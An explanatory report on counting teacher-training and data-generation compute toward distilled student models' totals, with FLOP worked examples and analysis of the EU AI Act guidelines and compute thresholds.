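# Rules for attributing teacher and data-generation compute to student models

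## How one model's training draws on another model's compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest published language models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Several governments use training compute to identify the models that need the closest attention, because developers can estimate it before training begins and it tends to rise with a model's abilities.

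A model's training compute is straightforward to count when the model learns only from text that people wrote. But developers often use one model to write, rewrite or score the training material for another, and the first model took compute to train and takes more to run. A law that sorts models by training compute therefore needs a rule for how much of that compute to include in the new model's total.

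### Teachers and students

A student is a model that is trained on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. Distillation means training a student to reproduce its teacher's behaviour. Synthetic data is a broader term for any training data that a model produced, even if the student isn't meant to copy the teacher's behaviour. For example, a web page that a model has rewritten as a list of questions and answers is synthetic data.

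How a student model learns from a teacher model depends on which of the teacher's outputs are used. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In ordinary training, the developer compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) to make that token more probable.

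The teacher can generate text that the developer adds to the student's training set, and the student then trains on it like any other text. This requires only the teacher's output. *StatLLaMA* (2026) points out that it therefore works even when the teacher is a closed model that outsiders can reach only through a commercial interface.

A student that learns from soft labels trains to match the probabilities its teacher assigns to all the possible next tokens. Suppose a training text continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". Ordinary training treats "Canberra" as the only correct token. A teacher might assign 90 percent to "Canberra" and 6 percent to "Sydney", and the student learns both probabilities. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes soft labels as a richer signal than text alone for this reason. Google used the method for the smaller models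 in *Gemma 2* (2024), training each student to minimize −Σ P_T log P_S, where P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for a token and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

Soft labels also take up far more storage than text. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and two bytes for each probability, the soft labels for one token of text take up about 256 kilobytes, and those for 100 billion tokens take up about 26 petabytes. *Vector-Quantized Soft Label Compression for Dataset Distillation* (2026) reports that even a small language-model experiment needed about 112 gigabytes of soft labels, which its compression method cut to 200 megabytes. Without such compression, developers often have to run the teacher alongside the student during training or train the student on generated text instead.

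Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes that training on enough text sampled from a teacher has the same objective as training on the teacher's probabilities, because the samples give an unbiased estimate of those probabilities. On-policy distillation mixes the two methods by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, three Chinese model families, use it in the later stages of training.

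*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces distillation to work on image classification by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015, and its extension to whole generated sequences to Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush in 2016. The scale has grown since then. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues call synthetic data "a standard component" of language-model training. They cite Nemotron-CC, a dataset whose makers rephrased two trillion tokens of web text, and they generated more than a trillion tokens in their own experiments. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that strong-to-weak distillation, used in post-training, let the team build its lightweight models with much less compute.

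### The three amounts in dispute

Training a student of this kind draws on three separate amounts of compute. Own training compute is what the developer uses to update the student's parameters. Generation compute is what the teacher uses to produce text or soft labels for the student. Teacher training compute is what was used earlier to train the teacher itself.

The compute used to train a student model belongs in its total. The disagreement is about whether to also count the compute used to train the teacher and to generate data with it. Generation compute grows with the amount of data the teacher produces, while teacher training compute is fixed before teaching starts, regardless of how much data the teacher then produces or how many students it teaches.

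All three can be estimated from a model's size and the amount of text it processes. The usual approximations come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

- running a model over D tokens takes about 2ND FLOP;
- training a model on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP.

The factor of 2 comes from matrix multiplication, which accounts for nearly all of the computation. In one run through the model, called a forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, so it performs two operations per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains that the backward pass takes about twice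 as much compute as the forward pass because it needs gradients with respect to both the inputs and the weights of each layer. The backward pass therefore adds about four operations per parameter per token, for a training total of about six. Researchers still use these factors, for example in *ScAn-Bench* (2026).

A frozen teacher needs only the forward pass because its parameters don't change. Its compute for a student is therefore about 2ND FLOPs, whether it generates new text or assigns probabilities to existing text.

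N should include only active parameters, those the model uses on a given token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the network. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active per token, trained on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters, whereas using total parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, about thirty times too much. D is the number of tokens processed, so text that the developer trains on twice counts twice.

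The formulas are rough but good enough for this purpose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares 6ND with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed one 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6 percent. The simple formula is less accurate for small models that process long texts, because the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, takes a larger share of the compute.

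### Engineers already choose what to count

Researchers who study distillation have had to decide which of these amounts to include, because the answer determines whether distillation saves anything. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study led from Apple, write the cost of training a student on soft labels as a sum of three terms. With the approximations above, and with S for student and T for teacher, it comes to

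Total ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + a·(2·N_T·D_S) + b·(6·N_T·D_T)

The three terms are, in order, the student's own training compute, generation compute and teacher training compute. The second term includes the student's token count because the teacher processes every token the student trains on. If the teacher writes text instead, the term uses the number of tokens the teacher writes. The weights a and b are between zero and one and set how much of the teacher's compute the developer chooses to count.

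Busbridge and colleagues consider the four combinations of zero and one for the weights a and b. With both at zero, the teacher adds nothing to the student's compute total. With only a at one, the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the developer counts only the compute used to run it. With only b at one, the developer trains a teacher and reuses its stored soft labels for so many students that the compute used to produce them is negligible for each one. With both at one, the developer trains a teacher and runs it for a single student. They find that if the total includes the teacher's training, ordinary training always yields a better student for the same compute. If a teacher already exists, distillation is more efficient up to a compute budget that grows with the size of the student.

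Thinking Machines Lab compared two ways of raising an 8-billion-parameter student's score on a mathematics test from 60 to 70 percent. It estimated that training on more teacher-written solutions would take 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the student and 3.4 × 10^21 for the teacher. On-policy distillation took 8.2 × 10^19 for the student and 8.4 × 10^19 for the teacher. The reduction in compute is about thirtyfold if the comparison includes writing the solutions, and about ninefold if it leaves that out, as when someone has already published them. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher.

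These are budgeting exercises, and a developer can pick whichever setting fits its own situation. A regulator has to fix one for everybody.

### A worked example

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law presumes that a model is risky or places duties on its developer. It works as a first filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes thresholds as a useful "pre-screen" for identifying models that may be highly capable, while arguing that they do little about what happens after training. Three levels matter most:

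- 10^23 FLOP. Above this level, European Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission's *General FAQ* equates the figure with a model of about one billion parameters trained on a large dataset.
- 10^25 FLOP. Above this level, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.
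- 10^26 FLOP. This is the usual American figure. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) takes it from the US AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule. Its median projection is that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will have passed 10^26.

In an invented but realistic example, the teacher has 400 billion parameters, all of them active, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which makes it similar to Llama 3.1 405B. The teacher then generates 1 trillion tokens of text, of which the student's developer keeps 100 billion and discards the rest. The student has 8 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, including the 100 billion from the teacher.

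| Amount | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher training compute | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Generation compute | 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion | 8 × 10^23 |
| Own training compute | 6 × 8 billion × 10 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |

Generating the teacher's data takes more compute here than training the student, even though only one in a hundred of the student's training tokens came from the teacher. The generation figure excludes the compute the teacher uses to process prompts, which would raise it somewhat. Training the teacher took far more compute than either, 75 times as much as training the student.

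The student's own training compute is about 5 percent of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Adding data-generation compute brings the total to 1.28 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 13 percent of the threshold. Adding the teacher's training compute brings it to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The choice of what to count makes no difference at the other two thresholds, 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, because all three totals fall between them.

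The generation figure depends on how the teacher is used. If the student learned from soft labels on all 10 trillion of its tokens, the teacher would have to process every one of them, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total would then be about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding the teacher's training, and extending the run to 12 trillion tokens would push it past the threshold. A small teacher would add much less. Niklaus and colleagues found that, for most kinds of rephrasing they tested, using a generator with more than about one billion parameters helped the student little or no further. Generating a trillion tokens with a teacher of that size would take only 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half a percent of the compute for the example student's own training.

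All of these totals are arithmetically correct, and they all describe the same student model. Yet European law would presume that the model poses systemic risk under only one of them. Which of the three amounts should count as the student's training compute, and what share of each?

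## What an attribution rule is for, and how to judge one

An attribution rule decides how much teacher and data-generation compute to count in a student model's total, and how good the rule is depends on what the total is for. Regulators use compute figures to predict how capable a model will be, to record the resources that went into it, and to find the developers with the most resources. For a model that learns only from human text, one number serves all three purposes reasonably well, because the developer that paid for the compute also got the capability. But part of a student model's capability comes from compute that somebody spent on the teacher, perhaps earlier and for other reasons.

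### Three purposes for one figure

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue for using training compute as an early proxy for capability because it tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to cut without making the model worse, can be estimated before training, rises with cost, and can be checked by outsiders without revealing trade secrets. More compute correlates with lower loss (fewer errors in predicting text), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy" and would use it only as an initial filter. They argue that crossing a threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results should mostly decide which safeguards the developer needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*,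 a law journal article, also treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny.

A compute figure can also measure what a project consumed. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose counting everything a developer spends on a model, including failed branches and the training of a teacher. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That sum left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, which had served as a teacher. They would exempt free, openly available models and datasets, partly because their history is often impossible to trace.

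An account of this kind has no obvious stopping point, since a teacher may have had its own teacher. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, extend the problem to model designs. Suppose a model above the threshold helps its developer discover a more efficient design, and a new model with that design falls below the threshold. Should the new model count as covered because of where its design came from?

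Identifying the best-resourced developers is another, separate task. Heim and Koessler value the link between compute and cost because it keeps burdens off small companies and academics. At the prices they assume, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so the teacher in the worked example would have cost about $25 million to train and the student about $340,000. If a start-up trained that student on text bought from the teacher's developer, a rule that included the teacher's training would count the start-up among the industry's big spenders. If the teacher's developer also trained the student, that company would already be identifiable from the teacher's own compute.

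Ball and Ramakrishnan would look at the company directly, for example at its yearly spending on AI research or compute. A company-wide total counts a teacher and its student once each, so attribution matters only when a teacher's outputs pass from one company to another. California already combines the two approaches. Its law singles out "large" frontier developers by revenue above $500 million, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

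Other advisers prefer to keep compute as the main criterion. An expert group convened by California's governor warned that thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as headcount, "may inadvertently ignore key players", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). LawAI, a legal research institute, also prefers compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures. Distillation lends some support to the warning, since a small company with access to a strong teacher may produce a more capable model than one would expect from its budget.

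### Does compute still predict capability?

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. Small models keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of the parameters, and on one public leaderboard the best scores among models under 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Hooker attributes much of this progress to better data and training methods, including synthetic data from stronger teachers. Existing thresholds ignored this synthetic data because it added nothing to the student's own FLOP. No government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26. Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that changes each year to capture roughly the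 top 5 to 10 percent of models, ranked on an index of several measures.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. A first filter can be crude if closer examination follows, but it has to be usable before the model exists, which rules out capability tests. They also expect the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually, leaving time to adjust. They argue that a developer trying to evade a threshold can't simply use less compute and keep the same capability.

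That last argument assumes a fixed training method, but switching to distillation changes the method. Distillation also fits poorly with Heim and Koessler's treatment of more efficient methods as ordinary progress. Busbridge and colleagues found that its savings vanish once the total includes the teacher's training, so distillation moves much of the required compute into another model's total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how developers can then reach comparable capabilities with much less compute and may stay below a threshold entirely.

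Part of Hooker's objection is therefore about how regulators count compute, and a better attribution rule could address it. The rest would remain under any attribution rule, because better data selection and model design improve a model without any large, uncounted use of compute.

Heim and Koessler's advice on what to count is also dated. They recommended measuring only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of text, because later stages usually added only about 1 percent more compute. By 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were reporting industry estimates of 10 to 20 percent. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a set of hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77 percent. The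 extra training likely used less than 10 percent as much compute as the original run, though o1-high also used more compute when answering.

Epoch AI concludes that a simple sum of FLOP is becoming a worse proxy for capability, but it still considers compute useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. This is close to Heim and Koessler's position. Every regime surveyed in *Beyond Training* still uses training compute as the trigger for its obligations.

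### Four tests

These purposes suggest four tests for an attribution rule:

- Capability tracking: equally capable models have equal figures, and more capable models have higher ones.
- Additivity: the figures for all models sum to the compute that developers actually spent, with nothing counted twice or left out.
- Advance knowledge: the developer can work out the figure, at least roughly, before training begins.
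- Division invariance: the figure stays the same if developers divide the same work differently among datasets or companies.

Compute and capability are only loosely related, so an attribution rule can track capability only to some degree. At a strict minimum, it should give two identical models the same compute figure.

Additivity matters most for an account of resources. It would also help with enforcement. A regulator that knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can estimate the total operations and compare the estimate with the sum of the company's declared figures. Erben and colleagues give up additivity in several places to keep the figure closer to capability. They leave out experimental runs that the developer discarded. They would record a mixture of experts made from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each as 10^25, the largest single figure, instead of the sum of 10^26,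 because combining models doesn't necessarily create new capabilities. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way.

Developers need to know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, because some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, have to be in place during training. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer typically knows this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. The developer of a student can plan the model's size and token count, but the teacher may be a closed model whose training compute is secret. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates, such as those based on the market price of compute. Estimating is much harder when a rule depends on future events, such as how many other students will use the same teacher.

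Division invariance prevents a developer from lowering a student's total by reorganizing the same work on paper. If a rule counted only compute that the student's developer ran itself, buying the worked example's generated text from a supplier would cut the student's total from 1.28 × 10^24 to 4.8 × 10^23 without changing the student's parameters. Casper and colleagues try to prevent this by counting purchases and by treating companies in a formal partnership as one developer. Their exemption for open resources creates another loophole, since a developer could publish a half-finished model and then build on it without counting the compute already used. They suggest that regulators count anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months.

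Exemptions for minor operations raise the same problem at the level of datasets. Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from tracking minor operations in detail, but only if these add up to less than 20 percent of training compute. If the limit applied to each dataset separately, a developer could split one large dataset into several small ones and leave them all out.

### Why additivity and capability tracking conflict

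Suppose two copies of the example teacher were each trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. One teaches a single student and the other teaches ten. All eleven students are identical in every parameter, and each used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP of its own training compute. Generation compute can be ignored here.

If a rule divides each teacher's training compute among its students, so that their shares sum to the teacher's compute, the first teacher's only student has a total of 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP. The other teacher's ten students have 4.1 × 10^24 each if they share equally. The European threshold of 10^25 lies between these totals, so the law would presume that the first teacher's student poses systemic risk but not that the other ten do, even though all eleven models are identical.

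Dividing the teacher's compute unequally among the students doesn't help. Let T be a teacher's training compute, s a student's own training compute and x the figure that all eleven students should have. Additivity requires x = s + T for the only student and 10x = 10s + T for the group of ten. Subtracting the students' own compute gives x − s = T and 10(x − s) = T, which are both true only if T is zero. The same holds if the rule assigns the students any fixed, nonzero fraction of the teacher's compute.

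Each solution has a different drawback. The last column totals the figures for all thirteen models, which actually took 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in total to train.

| Treatment of the teachers' training compute | Only student | Each of the ten | Sum for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided among each teacher's own students | 3.65 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| Left with the teachers | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
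| Pooled and divided among all students | 7.0 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| Added in full to every student, and kept by the teachers | 3.65 × 10^25 | 3.65 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^26 |

Leaving the compute with the teachers satisfies additivity and treats identical students identically. But it gives a distilled student the same compute figure as a weaker model of the same size trained on the same amount of ordinary text. Hooker criticised this gap in the count.

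Pooling drops the premise that a teacher's compute should be attributed to its own students. It makes the eleven figures equal only by attributing to each student compute from a teacher it never used. No developer could calculate its own figure without knowing what all the others were doing.

One could also deny that identical models deserve identical treatment. Heim and Koessler stress that a model's risk depends on both its capability and its circumstances, such as how widely people use it. Ten copies in ten companies' products might reach more people than one copy would. That would be a reason to scrutinize the ten more, but dividing the teacher's compute among them gives each a lower figure.

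The conflict is worse when the teacher is also on the market. An additive rule that moves compute to the students has to subtract it from the teacher, so the teacher's figure would fall to zero even though it is as capable as before.

A regulator therefore has to choose between the two tests. A rule meant to account for resources should keep additivity, even though its figure would indicate little about how capable a particular student is. A capability filter doesn't need additivity, because it compares each model with a threshold separately and never adds the figures together. Measuring the student's performance directly would also mean giving up additivity. A regulator could avoid relying on one number by requiring the itemized reports that Casper and colleagues propose, which list student, generation and teacher compute separately, but each legal threshold would still need a rule for combining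 them.

Dropping additivity doesn't settle which figure a capability filter should use. In the example, 4.8 × 10^23 and 3.65 × 10^25 both treat the eleven students alike but differ by a factor of 76. Choosing one of them, or a figure between them, requires knowing how much a teacher's training compute improves the data it produces and how much of that improvement reaches the student. Erben and colleagues consider this exceptionally difficult to quantify, even for a regulator with full access to the training records.

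## What the European Union counts

The European Union counts compute by activity, without trying to measure how much of a teacher's training reaches its student. Running a teacher to produce data for a student counts toward the student's total unless the data is public, but training the teacher doesn't count. The AI Act itself settles only the part about generating data, and the rest comes from guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025.

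### The Act and the guidelines

Article 51(2) of the AI Act bases the presumption of systemic risk on the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. According to Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, this covers compute used for any activity meant to make the model more capable before its release. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

The Act therefore provides a basis for counting generation compute, but it is unclear whether teacher training compute counts. If a developer trains a teacher only to produce data for one student, that training could be called an activity intended to enhance the student. This is much harder to argue if the developer trained the teacher to sell it.

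The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these provisions. The Commission published them on 18 July, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. They don't bind providers, the Act's term for companies that develop a model and put it on the market under their own name, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

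### Two meanings of training compute

The annex to the guidelines defines training compute in two ways, and which one applies depends on the threshold:

- For the 10^23 FLOP criterion, which identifies general-purpose models, only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts. This is the student's own training compute.
- For the 10^25 FLOP presumption, the cumulative amount counts. As a general rule, providers should include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

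These definitions are in points 118 and 119. The guidelines' own cross-references are out by three and lead to points 115 and 116.

In the worked example, the student's own training compute is enough to make it a general-purpose model. Its provider must therefore keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Whether the stricter duties for systemic risk also apply depends on the cumulative compute.

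Using two definitions can produce an odd result for very small students. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains on soft labels from the example teacher for 15 trillion tokens. Its own training compute is 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the lower threshold, while the teacher's forward passes take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the higher one. The presumption of systemic risk applies only to general-purpose models, and the student's own training compute is too low to meet the criterion for one. The Commission still allows a model below 10^23 FLOP to qualify if it is exceptionally general and competent at a wide range of tasks.

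### What the cumulative amount includes

Under point 120, the provider should count the forward passes used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including those for data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10.

In the worked example, the student's developer keeps only a tenth of what the teacher writes, so counting the kept tokens alone would give a total of 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 1.28 × 10^24. The provider can't reduce the figure by running the teacher at lower numerical precision, a common way to make generation cheaper, because the Commission counts every operation equally.

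Under point 121, if a developer merges or averages several models' weights (their learned parameters), or starts training from existing weights, the compute that produced those weights counts. This point can also cover a student made by pruning, which means deleting parts of a large model and then training what remains to imitate the original. An 8-billion-parameter student pruned from the example teacher would keep about 2 percent of its parameters. The Commission doesn't say whether all of the teacher's training compute counts toward such a student or only a share. The full amount seems the more natural reading, because the developer trained all of the teacher's parameters together.

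Point 122 lists compute that a provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- training the parent models used in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training;
- evaluations and other tests that don't improve the model;
- research that improves the model only through what people learned from it, including failed experiments in generating data;
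- repeating calculations to save memory.

The exclusion of parent models is an exception to the Commission's general rule, since a teacher's training plainly contributes to what its student can do. The Commission gives no reason for this exclusion, but it justifies the one for public data on the grounds that synthetic text "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". That could make synthetic data hard to identify, but publishing a dataset doesn't make it any less useful to the student.

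The annex doesn't mention soft labels by name, but the forward passes a teacher runs to produce them should count in the same way as if the teacher had written the text. One could argue that assigning probabilities to existing text isn't generating synthetic data, but the general rule covers all compute that contributes to capability, and the exclusion for parent models covers only their training.

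The table applies these points to four versions of the example student. Each has 8 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens.

| How the student uses the teacher | What counts | Cumulative compute (FLOP) | Share of the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the teacher's text, which is public | Own training | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Trains on the same text, kept private | Own training and generation | 1.28 × 10^24 | 13% |
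| Trains on soft labels for every token | Own training and the teacher's forward passes | 8.5 × 10^24 | 85% |
| Starts from pruned teacher weights, then trains on the private text | Own training, generation and teacher training | 3.7 × 10^25 | 373% |

The law would presume systemic risk only for the pruned student. The students in the first two rows could have identical parameters, yet one total is more than two and a half times the other. The European rule therefore fails division invariance, because a developer can lower the figure by publishing the data. The annex doesn't define "publicly accessible", and it doesn't specify who must have generated the data or when it must have become public. As worded, a developer that publishes its own synthetic text no longer has to count the compute used to generate it. In practice this option is mainly useful for text, because soft labels take up much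 more storage.

Developers can also easily reclassify discarded data as a failed experiment. Suppose the developer had generated half of the trillion tokens with one set of prompts, found them all useless, and generated the other half with a different set. It could call the first half a failed experiment and leave out 4 × 10^23 FLOP. But if it had run both halves through the same filter and the filter had rejected the entire first half, all of the compute would count.

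The annex has no rule for dividing generation compute among several users of the same private dataset. If ten developers bought the example's text, each would apparently have to count the full 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Data from another company's model

A developer often can't isolate the compute behind its synthetic data unless it ran the teacher on its own chips. In that case, it can use one of the guidelines' two estimation methods, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilization (the share of peak speed they reached). For Nvidia's H100 chips, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50 percent utilization. At those values, the example's 8 × 10^23 FLOP of generation would take about 450,000 chip-hours.

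A developer that buys text, or obtains it from a closed model through a commercial interface, may not know how large the teacher is or how much text the supplier generated and discarded. If the buyer of the example's 100 billion tokens assumed that the supplier had discarded nothing, it would report 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of the true total.

In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published a draft for comment. The *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* acknowledged that a provider might be unable to calculate the compute used to generate data with somebody else's model, and might not know the rejection rate. The draft would have accepted reasonable estimates if the provider documented its method. It had no exemption for public data, so a provider would have had to estimate the compute behind any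 synthetic text it knew it was using.

The draft also left the treatment of teachers open. It counted activities that were part of a model's training or fed directly into it, such as synthetic data generation. It excluded activities before the large pre-training run, such as research, prototyping and small test runs. A teacher is trained before its student's pre-training, which suggests that the teacher's training would have been excluded. But developers often generate synthetic data before pre-training too, and the draft counted that.

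The final text settles the question about teachers by explicitly excluding them. Providers no longer have to trace synthetic data from public sources. They still have to trace synthetic data from private sources, but the Commission allows more error. The draft would have presumed an approximation valid if it changed the result by less than 5 percent. The final text accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent, as long as the provider documents its assumptions and the uncertainties.

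A 30 percent margin is much too small to cover an unknown rejection rate like the one in the example, but it can change a model's status near the threshold. A provider could report 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25 and still be within the margin.

Before a large run begins, providers must also estimate the whole cumulative amount of compute, including any generation compute they plan to use. The AI Office's draft would have required only an estimate of pre-training compute at that stage. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, the provider must keep monitoring its compute for as long as it develops the model. The rule does reasonably well on advance knowledge when a developer generates its own data, since the developer usually decides how much it needs before training the student.

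### Does a distilled model inherit the original's compute?

At least one law firm has read the guidelines differently. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a distilled model's compute total must include the original model's FLOP under the 10^23 criterion. On that reading, every student of a large teacher, however small, would be a general-purpose model. The total for the 1-billion-parameter student described above would rise from 9 × 10^22 FLOP to more than 3.6 × 10^25.

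The annex doesn't support counting a teacher's training compute toward the lower threshold for a student that starts from fresh parameters. Only compute that directly updates the model's own parameters counts toward that threshold, and the teacher's training updated different parameters. Point 122 leads to the same answer. It excludes parent training from the cumulative amount, which is the broader of the two measures and already includes every update to the model's parameters, so it would make little sense for the narrower measure to include parent training.

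DLA Piper's reading works better for a distilled model that keeps some of the original's weights, as a pruned student does, because the earlier training directly shaped those weights. The word "distilled" covers both students that inherit weights and students that don't, so a provider needs to know where the student's initial weights came from before it can apply the rule.

### Students made by the teacher's own developer

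A distilled model might also acquire its teacher's legal status without adding any compute. The duties for systemic-risk models apply throughout a model's "lifecycle". In point 23, the European Commission observes that techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it defines "model" broadly. The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the same provider later develops "downstream" of that run is part of the same model.

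If this covers distillation by the same provider, the example student would count as part of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP teacher, regardless of the student's own total of 1.28 × 10^24 FLOP. Under point 24, the provider would have to extend its continuous assessment of the teacher's risks to the student and keep the documentation for both up to date.

The wording also supports a narrower reading, which fits the example better. A footnote defines the large pre-training run as the foundational run that uses a large amount of data to build a model's general capabilities. A student that starts from fresh parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens has such a run, so its own lifecycle should begin there. The AI Office's draft explicitly treated models from separate large pre-training runs by one developer as distinct. The final guidelines omit that sentence, and the Commission doesn't explain why. A pruned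 student with only brief further training has no foundational run of its own, so it would belong to the teacher's lifecycle on either reading.

Under a parenthesis in point 122, the exclusion for parent models applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Suppose a provider has a teacher of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and distils the example student from it. Even if the Commission regarded the two as one model, the provider wouldn't have to add their training compute together, although the sum would exceed 10^25. Only a teacher that already has systemic-risk status could pass that status to the student by being regarded as the same model.

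The Commission's guidelines, not the AI Act's Code of Practice, determine which models and providers the Act's duties cover. The Code is a voluntary set of measures for fulfilling those duties.

A company that changes another company's model becomes the provider of the changed model if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute, a threshold of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the example teacher. If the original poses systemic risk, the changed model then automatically has the same status. The Commission justifies the relative threshold by pointing out that models with more parameters take more compute to train further. That reasoning applies only when the company is training the original model's parameters, so it doesn't fit a student with its own parameters.

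If a start-up spent 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP on fine-tuning the teacher, it would use just over 1 percent of the compute used to train the teacher and wouldn't become the provider of the fine-tuned model. If it spent the same amount on training a separate, much smaller student with text from the teacher, it would have all the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model provider. It wouldn't have to manage systemic risk in either case. However, the fine-tuned model is still a version of a model whose original provider has assessed those risks, while no one is required to have assessed them for the student.

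### Rebuttal and designation

Under the Act, the compute figure creates only a presumption about how capable a model is. A provider can contest it by arguing that its model is less capable, and the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities exceed what would be presumed from its compute.

A provider that wants to rebut the presumption sends its arguments with its notification. It must show that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also advises providers to describe the model's size, data and training techniques. The Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and it won't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. The provider must comply with the systemic-risk duties until the Commission accepts its arguments.

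Some student models might need this procedure. The example student exceeds the threshold if it trains on soft labels for 12 trillion tokens, with about 94 percent of its total compute coming from running the teacher. An 8-billion-parameter model barely above the threshold would probably have a good case, because the standard is tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which keep rising.

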